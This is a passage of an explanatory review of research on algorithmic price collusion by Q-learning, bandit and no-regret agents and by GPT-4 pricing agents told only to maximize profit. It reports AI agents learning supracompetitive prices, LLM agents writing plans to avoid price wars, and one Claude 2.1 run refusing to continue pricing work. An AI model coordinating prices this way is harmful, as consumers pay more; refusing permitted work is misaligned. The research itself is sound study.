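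In another test, each of the 2,048 trained agents played against a scripted grim-trigger opponent that began by cooperating. Within four periods, 1,577 agents (77 percent) undercut it and so set off permanent low prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the agents have no working model of their opponent. The agents failed to recognize the threat from an opponent they had not faced in training, but this test does not measure whether they punish price cuts themselves.

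### Changing partners

Calvano and colleagues paired agents from different sessions to test whether an agent that has learned to punish price cuts does so with any partner. They turned exploration off but let the agents keep updating their Q-tables. The profit gain fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent, then rose again as the new partners adapted to each other. This relearning took less than a tenth of the original training time and ended at a somewhat lower profit gain than before. With exploration turned back on, the agents recovered their original level. Calvano and colleagues described the coordination as almost completely specific to the pair, but took the quick recovery as a sign that earlier training still helped somewhat.

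Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, ran a stricter test by matching trained agents with rivals they had never met. They argue that this test matters because firms would probably train their pricing programs in a simulation before using them. They used the same kind of market with 20 available prices and froze the agents' tables before rematching them. The high prices disappeared and did not return as play continued. Even when the training runs had differed only in their random numbers, the agents mostly ended up pricing as they would in a market that opened only once. Eschenbaum and colleagues compare this to overfitting, in which a program learns the peculiarities of its training examples and then fails on new ones.

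Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the frozen test with the original 15 prices. Across 2,000 random matchings, the average price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, and in 7.4 percent of the matchings prices were below the competitive level. The index was almost the same, at 0.138, when the two agents had charged the same price in their old pairs. To keep prices high, the agents therefore needed both a common price and compatible routes back to it from other states, and they had learned those routes only with their old partners.

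From this, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that collusion here is a convention specific to each pair of agents, and that no agent on its own has a rule for punishing price cuts. But agents that do punish price cuts might also fail to collude when rematched. After a punishment, both have to return to high prices together, and if they have learned different ways of doing so, each may respond to the other's attempt with another round of low prices. The rematching tests show that agents trained separately will not keep prices high when they first meet, but they cannot show whether a pair trained together relies on punishment.

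Eschenbaum and colleagues also found a way to make the high prices carry over, at least in some markets. They let each agent remember its own last price but not its rival's. Such an agent cannot respond to a rival's cut until its own price has changed, so ordinary retaliation can't be keeping these prices high. Courthoud (2021) gives a possible explanation in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*. He shows that agents can learn reward-punishment schemes that do not depend on the rival's actions, which he calls self-punishment. Under such a scheme, an agent that cuts its price loses money because of what its own strategy does next.

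### One cut or a whole plan

If an agent can punish itself, the forced-cut experiment has a weakness. After the forced period, the agent goes back to choosing prices from its own Q-table, so its loss reflects its own later prices as well as its rival's response. The cut might have been profitable if the agent had set different prices afterward.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that cutting the price for one period and then following the table again lost money in 946 of their 1,024 pairs (92 percent). On average, the cut raised immediate profit by 0.035 but lowered later, discounted profits by 0.208. They then held each partner's table fixed and used dynamic programming, a method for finding the best sequence of choices, to calculate the most profitable plan against it. This plan earned 17.5 percent more on average than the agent's usual behavior. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already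 doing as well as possible against their partners, and only one pair consisted of two such agents.

An invented example shows how a single price cut can lose money while a plan that begins with the same cut makes money. Two agents, A and B, both charge 1.78 and earn 0.323 each per period. If A cuts to 1.66 and both agents then follow their tables, they charge 1.54 in the next period and 1.78 after that. A gains about 0.03 and then loses about 0.07, so the cut loses money overall. But B's table has odd entries for situations that rarely arise. After a period in which A charges 1.66 and B charges 1.54, B charges 1.97. If A still charges 1.66 while B charges 1.97, B then returns to 1.78.

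A can take advantage of this by cutting its price to 1.66 and staying there. B's price then cycles through 1.78, 1.54 and 1.97, and by the market's formulas A earns 0.352, 0.230 and 0.427 in turn. That averages 0.336, about 4 percent more than A earned before.

Both tests give the right answer for this pair. Under the one-shot deviation principle, a strategy is optimal if there is no state in which changing a single action would improve it. A's strategy meets this condition at its usual prices but not in the state just after the cut, where its table sets the price at 1.54 although 1.66 would earn more in the long run. Calvano and colleagues themselves found that the agents' strategies were almost never an equilibrium in all 225 states.

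The average gain of 17.5 percent is surprisingly large. Against a rival that never reacted and stayed at 1.78, the best possible price cut would raise an agent's profit by only about 10 percent. Many of the best plans therefore probably do what A does and lead the partner into charging more than usual. (Some of the gain may also come from pairs with unequal prices, in which one agent had been charging too much.)

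These numbers are harder to reconcile with an earlier finding by Calvano and colleagues, who compared the agents' strategies with best responses at their usual prices and found an average loss of only 0.2 percent. They concluded that even the smartest opponent would have very little scope to exploit the agents. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso interpret the 0.2 percent as the gain from changing one price and then following the same table as before. If they are right, the results don't contradict each other.

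The 2020 article is ambiguous on this point. It describes a comparison with the best response to the rival's final strategy, which sounds like a whole plan. But it calculates that response by solving a system of linear equations, which fits better if the agent's later choices are held fixed. If the calculation did allow for whole plans, the two studies' factual findings conflict.

Differences in training do not seem to explain the gap. In the main tests, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained each pair for a fixed time and restarted play from random prices every 10,000 periods. To check whether this mattered, they trained five more pairs without restarts, using the original rule of stopping only when both strategies were stable. One-period cuts lost money in all five, and the best plan still gained 10.4 percent on average. Five pairs is a small sample, and running both calculations on the same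 tables would be the surest test.

A 2023 article by the economists who ran the 2020 experiment, written before these calculations existed, distinguishes genuine from spurious collusion. As *Learning to Charge More* explains the terms, collusion is genuine if a reward-punishment scheme sustains the high prices and spurious if the agents fail to discover a price cut that would be profitable. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, the 2023 article classifies the collusion learned in the 2020 setup as genuine because of how the agents respond to forced price cuts and because their prices depend on the discount factor. It classifies high prices that result from very optimistic starting values as spurious, although the 2020 article had described such agents as learning to collude almost perfectly. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso use the same terms for the deterrence they found, which they call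 incomplete because it is genuine against a one-period cut but spurious against the best plan.

On present evidence, the punishment seems incomplete. The agents' responses make the simplest kind of price cut unprofitable, and an agent that experiments with one cut at a time will usually learn to leave its price alone. But equilibrium and tacit collusion in the strict sense both require more. If the 17.5 percent figure is right, most pairs fall well short of equilibrium.

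### What the agents never learn

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso point to fading exploration as the reason the agents miss such profitable plans. As random prices become rarer, the agents spend nearly all their time near their usual prices and stop updating the rest of their tables. They no longer try the profitable price sequences, so nothing corrects their estimates of what those sequences would earn.

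This explanation implies that coordination should weaken when agents have more prices to choose from, because the same amount of exploration must cover many more entries. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained another 1,024 pairs for each of several grids, again for 2 million periods. The average price index was 0.64 with 15 prices, 0.33 with 50, 0.24 with 100 and 0.23 with 200. On the two finest grids, all the pairs ended up at almost exactly the same price.

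But the agents on those grids may have learned very little. An index of 0.24 corresponds to a price of about 1.58, which is also the price that the 2020 starting table favors before any learning. With 200 prices, a table has 8 million entries, four times the number of training periods. If the agents began with that starting table, most of its entries never changed. Calvano and colleagues, who let training run until strategies were stable, found a profit gain of 70 percent with 100 prices, compared with about 37 percent for an index of 0.24. The grid results show that coordination takes more training when there are more prices, but they leave open whether it would eventually appear.

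*Learning to Charge More* works out mathematically what a Q-table must look like for high prices to last. Its agents explore for a limited time and then always choose the price with the highest entry. Two conditions at the end of exploration are enough to lock in a high price forever. First, the high price must have the highest entry both in the state where exploration ends and in the state where all firms have just charged the high price. Second, in the latter state, no other price's entry can be larger than the value of charging the high price forever.

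Neither condition requires a price cut to actually be unprofitable. The Q-table entry for a cut may be low because earlier cuts led to price wars, or because the agent never tried one. *Learning to Charge More* proves that agents whose tables start at zero can lock in a high price without ever trying a cut, if they all happen to choose that price in every period of exploration. The proof guarantees only a tiny probability of this, at most about 1 in 50,000 for two firms and 15 prices, and doesn't estimate how often lock-in happens. The same argument applies to the competitive price if firms earn a profit at it, so chance during exploration can determine which price they end up charging.

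How the agents respond to a forced cut depends on the rest of the Q-table. If the high price has the highest entry in every state, the agents ignore the cut. This is naive collusion, and it is not an equilibrium, because a firm could undercut its rival forever. If the competitive price has the highest entry in every state except the one where all firms charged the high price, the agents have learned grim trigger, which is an equilibrium if they give the future enough weight. With a third kind of table, prices fall to the competitive level after a cut and then rise in steps, much like the gradual recovery in the simulations. The theory shows that a Q-table can represent any of these strategies, but not how often agents learn the two that punish cuts.

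The agents in the 2020 experiment responded to price cuts, so they were not naive, and they had also learned what a cut leads to. At the representative setting, random exploration alone visited each entry in the Q-table about 20 times, and *Learning to Charge More* notes that after long exploration, a low value for a price cut reflects learned punishment. The agents' estimates are probably less reliable for states further from their usual prices, which they seldom reached after their partners had settled on a strategy. Those estimates date mostly from when the partner was still behaving differently, and a profitable plan has to pass through those states.

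## Do the high prices come from good optimization or from incomplete learning?

Agents may charge high prices because they never discovered that a lower price would earn more. If so, more training or better information should bring prices down. But if a high price is the most profitable choice over time, better learners should find it more reliably. The experiments support the claim that stronger optimization finds socially harmful strategies only to the extent that high prices are in fact the most profitable choice. The Q-learning results are mixed on this point. A one-period price cut usually loses money, but the best plan against a fixed partner gained 17.5 percent.

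### Genuine and spurious collusion

Calvano and colleagues tested the two possibilities in their 2023 article, *Algorithmic collusion: Genuine or spurious?* Collusion is genuine if the threat of retaliation keeps prices high, and spurious if the agents are missing a chance to earn more.

To study spurious collusion by itself, researchers used a market in which genuine collusion is impossible. Two firms sell identical products that cost 1 to make, and customers will pay up to 2. If the agents have no memory, the only equilibrium is to price at cost, or one step above cost when they choose from a list of 15 prices, so any higher price must be a mistake.

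Calvano and colleagues ran this market 1,000 times with each of two exploration methods. The first was the random exploration used in their 2020 experiment, which fades over time. The second was optimistic initialization, in which every entry in the agent's table starts so high that the agent tries the prices one after another, without ever choosing at random.

With random exploration, prices almost always ended at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, whereas optimistic initialization left them far above cost. The same difference appeared when the agents could remember the last period but gave almost no weight to the future. Under random exploration, prices rose only as the discount factor rose, until patient agents earned more than 80 percent of the monopoly profit. These patient agents punished forced price cuts, but the optimistically initialized agents without memory or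 foresight did not.

Calvano and colleagues conclude that spurious collusion seems to come from optimistic initialization, a questionable way of exploring. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto warn against it in their standard textbook for environments that keep changing, and a market with a learning rival is one. By this account, the agents in the 2020 study genuinely colluded, since their high prices largely disappeared when they lacked memory or patience.

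That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because giving an agent memory also makes its learning problem much harder. Its table grows from 15 entries to 3,375. The exploration setting printed in the 2023 article implies about 2,500 random choices per agent, which is about 167 per entry without memory but less than one per entry with it. Unless that setting is a misprint or applied only to the memoryless agents, the agents classed as genuinely collusive had much less opportunity to learn than the ones that priced competitively.

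Optimistic starting values do not always produce spurious collusion. *Learning to Charge More* describes a 2025 proof by Bertrand and colleagues for the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by defecting, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The proof shows that the players can learn win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy that punishes defection, when a single Q-table controls both of them and its starting values are optimistic enough.

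### Learning from prices an agent did not charge

*The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023) compares two ways an agent can learn after each period. The usual Q-learning agent updates only the entry for the price it charged. The other agent also works out what every other price would have earned against the rival's actual price, and updates all of those entries at once.

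The firms sell identical products that cost them 2 per unit to customers who will pay up to 10, and they choose from 100 prices. The agents have no memory and ignore the future, so the competitive price is 2.03 or 2.13. The agents' initial estimates of the profit from each price are all between 10 and 20, although a firm can never earn more than 8 in a period.

When both agents updated the value estimate only for the price they had charged, the median final price in 100 simulations was 8.34 and the lowest was 5.06. When both updated the estimates for every price, all 100 simulations ended at 2.13. These agents also settled faster, after about 105 periods instead of 4,600.

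At a price of 8.34, each firm serves half the market and earns 3.17. A firm that undercut by one step would win every customer and earn about 6.2. The agent that updates only the entry for the price it chose doesn't undercut, because its entries for lower prices are out of date. It last tried those prices during the early search, when its rival was often charging even less and taking all the customers. As long as those entries stay below 3.17, the agent won't try the lower prices again and so won't correct the entries. Asker and colleagues prove that such agents can get stuck at any available price, depending on their starting values. Agents that ignore the future but update the entries for every price can settle only at an equilibrium of the one-shot market.

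To update every price, an agent must know its rival's price and how demand responds, which a real firm may not know. Calvano and colleagues object that such agents no longer learn entirely without supervision. Asker and colleagues answer that even a simple shopkeeper draws conclusions about prices other than the one currently charged. They also tested a much weaker assumption, that a higher price never increases sales. An agent that sells nothing at 6 can then lower its value estimates for 7, 8 and 9 without trying them. This assumption alone brought final prices down to between 2.03 and 3.84.

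These agents explored through optimistic initialization, so their high prices fit Calvano and colleagues' explanation. But random exploration does not always prevent high prices.

### How two agents can make the same mistake

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* how agents without memory can keep returning to a high price even while they experiment at random. Each agent's estimates depend on what the other was doing at the time, so the two sets of estimates become correlated. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling.

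In their smallest pricing example, two firms with no costs can charge either 0.5 or 2. Total demand is 3 minus the lower price, and the cheaper firm gets all of it. Each firm earns 1 if both charge 2, and 0.625 if both charge 0.5. A firm that charges 0.5 against a rival at 2 earns 1.25, and the rival earns nothing. The low price is therefore better for a firm whatever its rival does.

Suppose both agents have been charging 2 and have an entry of 1.00 for that price. Each has occasionally tried 0.5 while the other stayed at 2, earning 1.25, and these trials have raised its entry for 0.5 to 1.05. Both agents now switch to 0.5. The table shows how their entries change at a learning rate of 0.2, with no weight on the future and no further experiments.

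| Entries after | Update only the price charged: low, high | Update both prices: low, high |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.050, 1.000 | 1.050, 1.000 |
| 1 period | 0.965, 1.000 | 0.965, 0.800 |
| 2 periods | 0.965, 1.000 | 0.897, 0.640 |
| 3 periods | 0.965, 1.000 | 0.843, 0.512 |

In the first period both agents charge 0.5 and earn 0.625, less than their estimate for that price. If they update only the estimate for the price they charged, it falls to 0.965 while the estimate for the high price stays at 1.00, so both immediately return to 2. Neither agent learns that charging 2 against a rival at 0.5 earns nothing, because they left and returned to the high price together. The next time one of them tries 0.5 alone, its estimate for 0.5 rises to 1.02 and the cycle can begin again.

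Agents that update their value estimates for both prices learn in the first period that a price of 2 would have earned zero. Their estimate for 2 then falls faster than their estimate for 0.5, and they keep charging 0.5 permanently.

The example assumes that both agents switch at the same moment. If one switches first, the other loses its customers, lowers its estimate of what the high price earns and soon switches too, though the two may not return to the high price at the same time. Banchio and Mantegazza's main proofs likewise assume that the agents start with identical estimates. The system is chaotic when the starting estimates differ, but they argue that the agents still cooperate for a similar share of the time.

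They also calculated how much random exploration it takes to break the pattern in a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each have $2 and can put it into a pool that grows by a factor *g*, between 1 and 2, before they split it equally. Keeping the money is always better for a single player. Joint investment can nonetheless persist for some starting estimates unless the rate of random exploration is at least

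1 − √((2 − g) / g)

At g = 1.8, the players would have to choose at random two-thirds of the time before cooperation could no longer persist. Studies of Q-learning in games typically use random choice rates of 10 percent or less, and at 10 percent, cooperation can persist under the formula whenever g is above about 1.1. Even when cooperation can persist, some starting values lead to defection. Calvano and colleagues interpret the result as support for their view, since neutral starting values lead these agents to defect.

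The coupling occurs because an agent learns quickly about the action it is taking and slowly about the others. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that if an agent updates all its actions at the same rate, it learns any dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the rival does. Their result covers the finding of Asker and colleagues and fits Banchio and Skrzypacz's (2022) finding that additional feedback restores competition in first-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. With enough feedback, bidders can work out what their other bids would have earned.

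### Experiments that line up

Correlation can also arise in the timing of the experiments themselves. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Frontiers*, studied bandit algorithms, which treat each price as a gamble with an unknown average payoff. Their agents ignore the rival's price completely and so have no way to punish a cut. In its basic form, the algorithm gives each price an index:

average profit at that price + √(2 ln t / n)

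Here *t* is the number of periods so far and *n* is the number of times the agent has charged the price. The agent always charges the price with the highest index, so it returns to prices that have done well and to prices it has rarely tried. For a monopolist facing stable demand, this method is guaranteed to find the best price, and no other algorithm loses less profit in the long run while searching for it.

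Hansen and colleagues put two such agents in a market where each firm sells

0.48 − 0.9 × own price + 0.6 × rival's price

and production costs nothing. The competitive price is 0.4 and the monopoly price is 0.8. They let the agents choose among 91 prices for two million periods and varied how much random noise obscured the profits. When the noise was large, average prices ended near 0.4. When it was small, they were statistically indistinguishable from 0.8.

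The algorithm has almost no randomness of its own, so with little noise, two identical agents get nearly the same profits and try the same prices in the same periods. If both charge 0.8, each earns 0.192. By the demand formula, a firm that cut its price to 0.53 alone would earn 0.256. But if both agents try 0.53 together, each earns only 0.170 and rates the lower price as worse. Sales appear to fall by only 0.3 for each unit increase in price, while a firm raising its price alone would lose 0.9. Hansen and colleagues describe this as an upward bias in estimated price sensitivity. In this example, the estimated slope rises from -0.9 to -0.3, which makes customers look less sensitive to price than they are. With heavy noise, the agents no longer try the same prices together, so each can detect the effect of its own price.

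This is spurious collusion by Calvano and colleagues' definition, because a firm could earn more by undercutting. The algorithm optimizes very well, but it wrongly assumes that the firm has no competitors. Improving the data without correcting that assumption makes prices higher.

### When sound learning keeps prices high

The main evidence that high prices can reflect good optimization is that Calvano and colleagues' agents, which explored randomly, reached high prices mostly when they had the memory and patience that make punishment feasible. A simple failure to learn would not predict this. Asker and colleagues' experiments are a harder test because they can remove one large source of error while leaving punishment possible. Their agents remembered the last period's prices, had a discount factor of 0.95 and chose from a reduced set of 25 prices.

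| What the agent learns from each period | Median price, no memory or foresight | Median price, memory and foresight |
|---|---|---|
| Profit at the price it charged | 8.34 | 10.00 |
| The same, knowing that higher prices never raise sales | between 2.03 and 3.84 (full range) | 7.50 |
| Profit that every price would have earned | 2.13 | 6.25 |

The monopoly price is 10 throughout, and the highest competitive price is 2.13 in the middle column and 2.51 in the last. Patient agents with full information about current profits charged less than patient agents without it, but still more than twice the competitive price. Calvano and colleagues take this as evidence that genuine collusion persists even when agents learn better.

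Even these agents lack full information, because they can calculate what another price would have earned today but not how the rival would have responded tomorrow. Their estimates of what follows a price cut may therefore still reflect starting values and chance. When Asker and colleagues added random experimentation, the median price fell from 6.25 to 4.59, which suggests that some of the original price elevation also came from incomplete learning. With three firms and no added experimentation, the median was 3.34.

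Asker and colleagues also used the 25-price market to test how much of the price elevation depends on punishment. Among agents that updated their estimate only for the price they chose, the median price was 8.34 with neither memory nor foresight, 8.75 with memory alone and 10 with both. Agents that could not use punishment therefore covered more than three-quarters of the distance from the competitive price to 10. The remainder is not a reliable measure of punishment's contribution, because agents with foresight may reach high prices by a different route.

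Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues prove in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) that high prices can also arise when neither firm makes a mistake and neither program contains a threat. One firm in their model uses a learner with no swap regret. This means that, over a long run, if we take all the periods in which the learner charged a given price, no other price would have earned noticeably more on average in those periods. When both firms use such learners, prices become competitive, so some economists have proposed the property as a definition of competitive conduct. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that an auditor could check it from data.

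Arunachaleswaran and colleagues find that if one firm already uses such a learner, a second firm does best by drawing its prices from a fixed distribution and never reacting to anything. Prices then come close to the monopoly level, the first firm shares in the gains, and neither firm could do better by switching to another algorithm.

A small calculation shows why this can work. One customer will pay up to 1 for either of two identical products that cost nothing to make, so competition would push the price to about zero. Firm B draws its price at random each period, with probability 0.37/p that the price is at least *p*, for every *p* between 0.37 and 1. If firm A charges just under *p*, it wins the customer with probability 0.37/p and expects to earn about 0.37, whichever *p* it picks. By making its highest price slightly more likely, B can make almost 1 the most profitable price for A.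 B then makes the sale whenever its own price is lower, and also earns about 0.37 on average, so the customer pays about 0.74 on average.

A is doing as well as it can against B's prices, which do not depend on what A does. B could earn nearly 1 in a single period by charging slightly less than A, but if it did so regularly, A would learn to charge less. B holds back because of how A would respond, which complicates the claim that the outcome involves no threats. However, neither program has a rule for punishing the other, and A would cut its price only because that had become profitable. Whether or not this counts as a threat, the high prices do not depend on either program failing to learn, so better learning would not necessarily restore competition.

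Both explanations may apply within one market. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) study reinforcement-learning agents that trade on private information in a simulated financial market, and attribute their excess profits to two mechanisms. In one, the agents trade cautiously and punish suspected aggression, which they infer from the market price. In the other, the agents share a learning bias that makes each give up on aggressive trading after a few bad outcomes, so it never learns that such trading would have been profitable. Market conditions determine which mechanism operates, so a finding about one set of agents may not hold for another set that uses the same algorithm.

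### What more training, more information and better methods do to prices

More exploration usually lowers prices when agents have no way to punish. In Asker and colleagues' market without memory, a little random experimentation left the median price at 8.03, while a lot lowered it to 4.15. That is still about twice the competitive price, even though the agents had tried every price at least 48 times and were choosing at random 40 percent of the time when the experimentation ended. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites a study in which Q-learning agents showed no collusion once random exploration was large enough.

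Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion for agents that buy and sell a storable good, with an application to batteries in an electricity market. The agents see only past market prices and their own payoffs, yet they quickly arrived at decisions that looked collusive. Abada and Lambin attribute this to imperfect exploration rather than excessive sophistication. Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024), in *Collusion by mistake*, make the same argument for Q-learning agents and suggest that more sophisticated algorithms might increase competition.

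The speed of learning matters as well as the amount of exploration. *Learning to Charge More* cites a result by Dolgopolov (2024) for memoryless Q-learning in a prisoner's dilemma. When agents explore less often if the alternatives look much worse, cooperation can survive as exploration fades, but only if they learn fast enough. Waltman and Kaymak's memoryless firms explored in this way, and Calvano and colleagues attribute those firms' high profits to exploration that faded too quickly.

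For patient agents with memory, the effect of more training is less predictable. Experimentation lowered prices in Asker and colleagues' repeated market, but in the 2020 experiment three agents earned more when they explored longer and learned more slowly. Longer training can correct mistaken estimates that keep prices high, but it can also give agents time to learn to coordinate. *Learning to Charge More* cites Michael Rothschild's 1974 result that even a seller who experiments optimally can stop too early and settle on the wrong price, because at some point further experiments cost more than the seller expects to gain from them.

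Better information can lower or raise prices, depending on what the agent learns from it. In every comparison that Asker and colleagues made, agents set lower prices when they knew what other prices would have earned, and the excess over the competitive price disappeared when they also ignored future profits. Hansen and colleagues' bandit algorithms, however, set higher prices when there was less noise in their own profits.

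Better learning methods have mixed effects too. In the simulations in *Collusion by mistake*, some more sophisticated algorithms exploit the seemingly collusive ones. A firm whose rival overprices by mistake therefore has a reason to upgrade, which should erode spurious collusion. But this pressure on prices may be weaker than it seems. Hansen and colleagues point out that firms may jointly benefit from using models that wrongly omit their competitors, and Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that a firm choosing the best reply to a sound learner may push prices up.

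Other methods seem to make genuine collusion easier to reach. Calvano and colleagues report that Frick (2023) used actor-critic algorithms, which learn a pricing strategy directly alongside estimates of its value, and that these agents learned to collude genuinely, without supervision, and much faster than Q-learning agents. *Learning to Charge More* describes a theoretical result by Possnig (2023) that actor-critic agents choosing quantities have a positive probability of converging to a collusive equilibrium if they can condition on more than the previous period's price. Neither result, as reported, shows that these agents charge more than Q-learning agents would in the same market. Frick's result weakens the objection that algorithms need hundreds of thousands of periods to learn to collude, and it suggests that more efficient learners can reach genuine collusion sooner.

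## What do language-model pricing agents do when told only to maximize profit?

A Q-learning agent starts out knowing nothing about customers or competitors and needs hundreds of thousands of periods to learn. A large language model has already absorbed a great deal of text about business before anyone asks it for a price. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether such a model, told in everyday language to earn profit, would also end up charging high prices. Their main experiment ran in December 2023 and January 2024 on GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's strongest models. Newer models have long since replaced GPT-4, so the experiment is the historical starting point of this research and does not measure current systems. (When they repeated part of it with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, prices again ended above the competitive level.)

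### What the agent sees and writes

The agents compete in the same two-firm logit market as in the Q-learning experiments, with a competitive price of 1.473 and a monopoly price of 1.925. Fish and colleagues multiplied all quantities by 100, because "80.4 units sold" seemed more natural for a language model than "0.804 units". They also multiplied costs and prices by 1, 3.2 or 10 in different runs. This scaling doesn't change the economics, but a language model might treat $2 and $20 differently. All prices here are on the original scale.

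In every period, each firm sends its model a new prompt containing instructions and data. The prompt gives the agent's task, the cost of a unit and a price above which no customer would buy, which discourages absurdly high prices. It also lists both firms' prices and the agent's own sales and profits for the last 100 periods. It does not include the demand formula or any indication that the competitor is a program using the same model.

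A language model keeps no memory between requests, so the prompt also includes two short files, one for plans and one for insights, that the model wrote in the previous period. Each period, the model records its observations, rewrites both files and sets a price. In a test with a single seller, GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all 12 runs when it had these notes and in 6 of 12 when the researchers erased them between periods.

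The two firms can communicate only through their prices. Fish and colleagues also kept their prompts out of the models' training data, so one agent's notes cannot reach the other through a later version of the model.

The researchers chose GPT-4 because it was the only one of five models that could set prices well when it had no competitor. It earned 99 percent of the maximum profit in 96 percent of the periods after the first 100. None of the other four found the monopoly price in any run. Two of the three runs with Anthropic's Claude 2.1 ended within six periods because the model refused to continue, in one case on the grounds that its advice might "manipulate prices or take advantage of consumers".

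### Two wordings of the same goal

Fish and colleagues wrote two versions of the instructions. Both make the user's long-run profit the top priority and tell the agent to explore many pricing strategies. The first, which we call the profit wording, repeats that profit is the goal and tells the agent not to do anything that would undermine it. The second, the undercutting wording, permits risky or aggressive experiments and reminds the agent that it will typically sell more if it charges less than its competitor. Neither version mentions collusion, retaliation or price wars.

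With each wording, they ran the market 21 times for 300 periods each and averaged the results over the last 50 periods. Both wordings led to prices and profits above competitive levels. The average price under the undercutting wording was 1.689, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices (a price index of 0.48). Under the profit wording, prices were substantially higher and profits were close to the monopoly level.

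In some runs with the profit wording, prices rose above the monopoly price of 1.925. This is hard to explain as skillful collusion, because above that price both firms would earn more if they both charged less. At least some of the high prices therefore came from overshooting.

Unlike the profit wording, the undercutting wording includes the fact that lower prices sell more. Asker and colleagues had found that similar information lowers the prices Q-learning agents charge. To check whether it could explain the difference here, Fish and colleagues asked new agents, 20 times with each wording, whether pricing below a competitor typically sells more. The answer was always yes. GPT-4 could therefore supply the fact under either wording, though it may not have used it when choosing a price unless the instructions included it.

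A firm that wanted only an honest pricing assistant might easily have written either version of the instructions. Neither the firm nor a regulator reading them would see anything in the profit wording to suggest that it leads to higher prices.

### Hundreds of periods instead of hundreds of thousands

Prices can settle quickly. In an example run that Fish and colleagues print, which used slightly different instructions, the agent charged 1.50 and its competitor 3.75 in the first period. Over the next few periods both tried higher and lower prices. By period 7 they were charging 1.95 and 1.90, and by period 9 both charged 1.80, which gave each firm about 90 percent of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing. In its notes at that point, the agent recommended pricing slightly below the competitor but warned against dropping prices extremely low.

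The objection that Q-learning is too slow to matter in practice does not apply to these language-model agents. If a firm changed its price every five minutes, 300 periods would take 25 hours, whereas the Q-learning agents in the 2020 experiment would need about eight years. Even with one price change a day, 300 periods would take only ten months.

Language-model agents are faster than Q-learning agents because they start with much more knowledge. A Q-learning agent has to learn the value of each price separately, whereas GPT-4 can use a few sales figures to estimate how much a price it has never charged would earn. GPT-4's parameters stay fixed throughout the experiment, so it adapts only through the market data and its own notes in the prompt.

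This head start also makes the high prices harder to explain. Unlike a Q-table, which researchers can start from neutral values, a language model has no neutral starting point. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that the models' training text includes textbook accounts of competition among a few firms, which a model may draw on without being asked. A high price might therefore come from experience in the market, the training text, or both.

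Fish and colleagues say that no one can yet trace a model's tendency to avoid price wars back to particular training documents. They add that efforts to stop algorithmic collusion could make it more common, because court cases and research papers about it become training text for later models.

### What the agents write about price wars

The agents write down their plans, so Fish and colleagues could look there for the reasons behind the high prices. They split the plans from the main experiment into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that contained "price war" or "pricing war". They then classified these by similarity in meaning, and 221 were closer to avoiding a price war than to starting one. About 60 percent of the 221 came from agents with the profit wording, although those agents wrote slightly fewer sentences overall.

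A model's written reasons may have little to do with its choices. To test whether an agent's written plans affect its prices, Fish and colleagues developed a method they call implantation. They reset a finished run to just before a chosen period, replaced the agent's plans with one sentence from another run, emptied its insights file and had it choose a price again. They then compared the new price with the original.

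The researchers implanted three sentences about avoiding price wars and four about undercutting. They tested each sentence on both agents in 42 runs, in each of 12 early periods (periods 2 to 13). The sentences about avoiding price wars produced 3,024 new prices, which were on average 0.039 higher than the originals, or about 9 percent of the distance between the competitive and monopoly prices. The sentences about undercutting produced 4,032 new prices, which were on average 0.038 lower.

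| Implanted plan | Profit wording | Undercutting wording | Both wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid price wars | +0.020 | +0.058 | +0.039 |
| Undercut the competitor | −0.050 | −0.025 | −0.038 |

The price-war sentences had less effect on agents with the profit wording, and the undercutting sentences had more. Fish and colleagues infer that the profit wording already inclines agents to avoid price wars, even when the agents don't write about them.

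But each implant changed two things at once, because the agent also lost its insights file. Fish and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that the undercutting sentences moved prices in the opposite direction even though they had emptied the file in that test too. Because the file was emptied in both tests, its loss cannot explain the gap of 0.077 between their results, but it could account for much of either effect taken alone. If emptying the file raised prices by 0.03, for example, the price-war sentences would have added only about 0.01. Implanting a sentence unrelated to pricing strategy would have shown how much of each effect came from emptying the file.

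The experiment also doesn't show which part of the price-war sentences raised prices, because all three contain an instruction as well as a reason. One begins "Try to avoid drastic drops in our price", and another includes advice against constantly undercutting the competitor. A model that followed these instructions would keep its price up even if the sentences never mentioned a price war. The experiment is therefore good evidence that written plans affect prices, but weaker evidence that fear of retaliation does. It also measured only the next price, early in a run, while the main results come from the last 50 periods.

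These sentences are also rare, at 239 out of 88,419, or less than 0.3 percent. Fish and colleagues respond by sorting all the sentences into 20 groups by meaning. The group most typical of the profit wording is about keeping prices within a range that has been profitable, and the group most typical of the undercutting wording is about continuing to undercut. This confirms that the wording changes the agents' plans well beyond the few that mention price wars. However, a seller that ignored its competitor might also plan to keep its price where profits have been highest, so the most typical plans under the profit wording don't show a concern about retaliation.

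### Responses to a rival's price

Fish and colleagues also looked for signs of punishment in the prices themselves. Using periods 101 to 300, they estimated how each agent's price depended on the two prices from the period before:

price = constant for the firm and run + a × own last price + b × rival's last price

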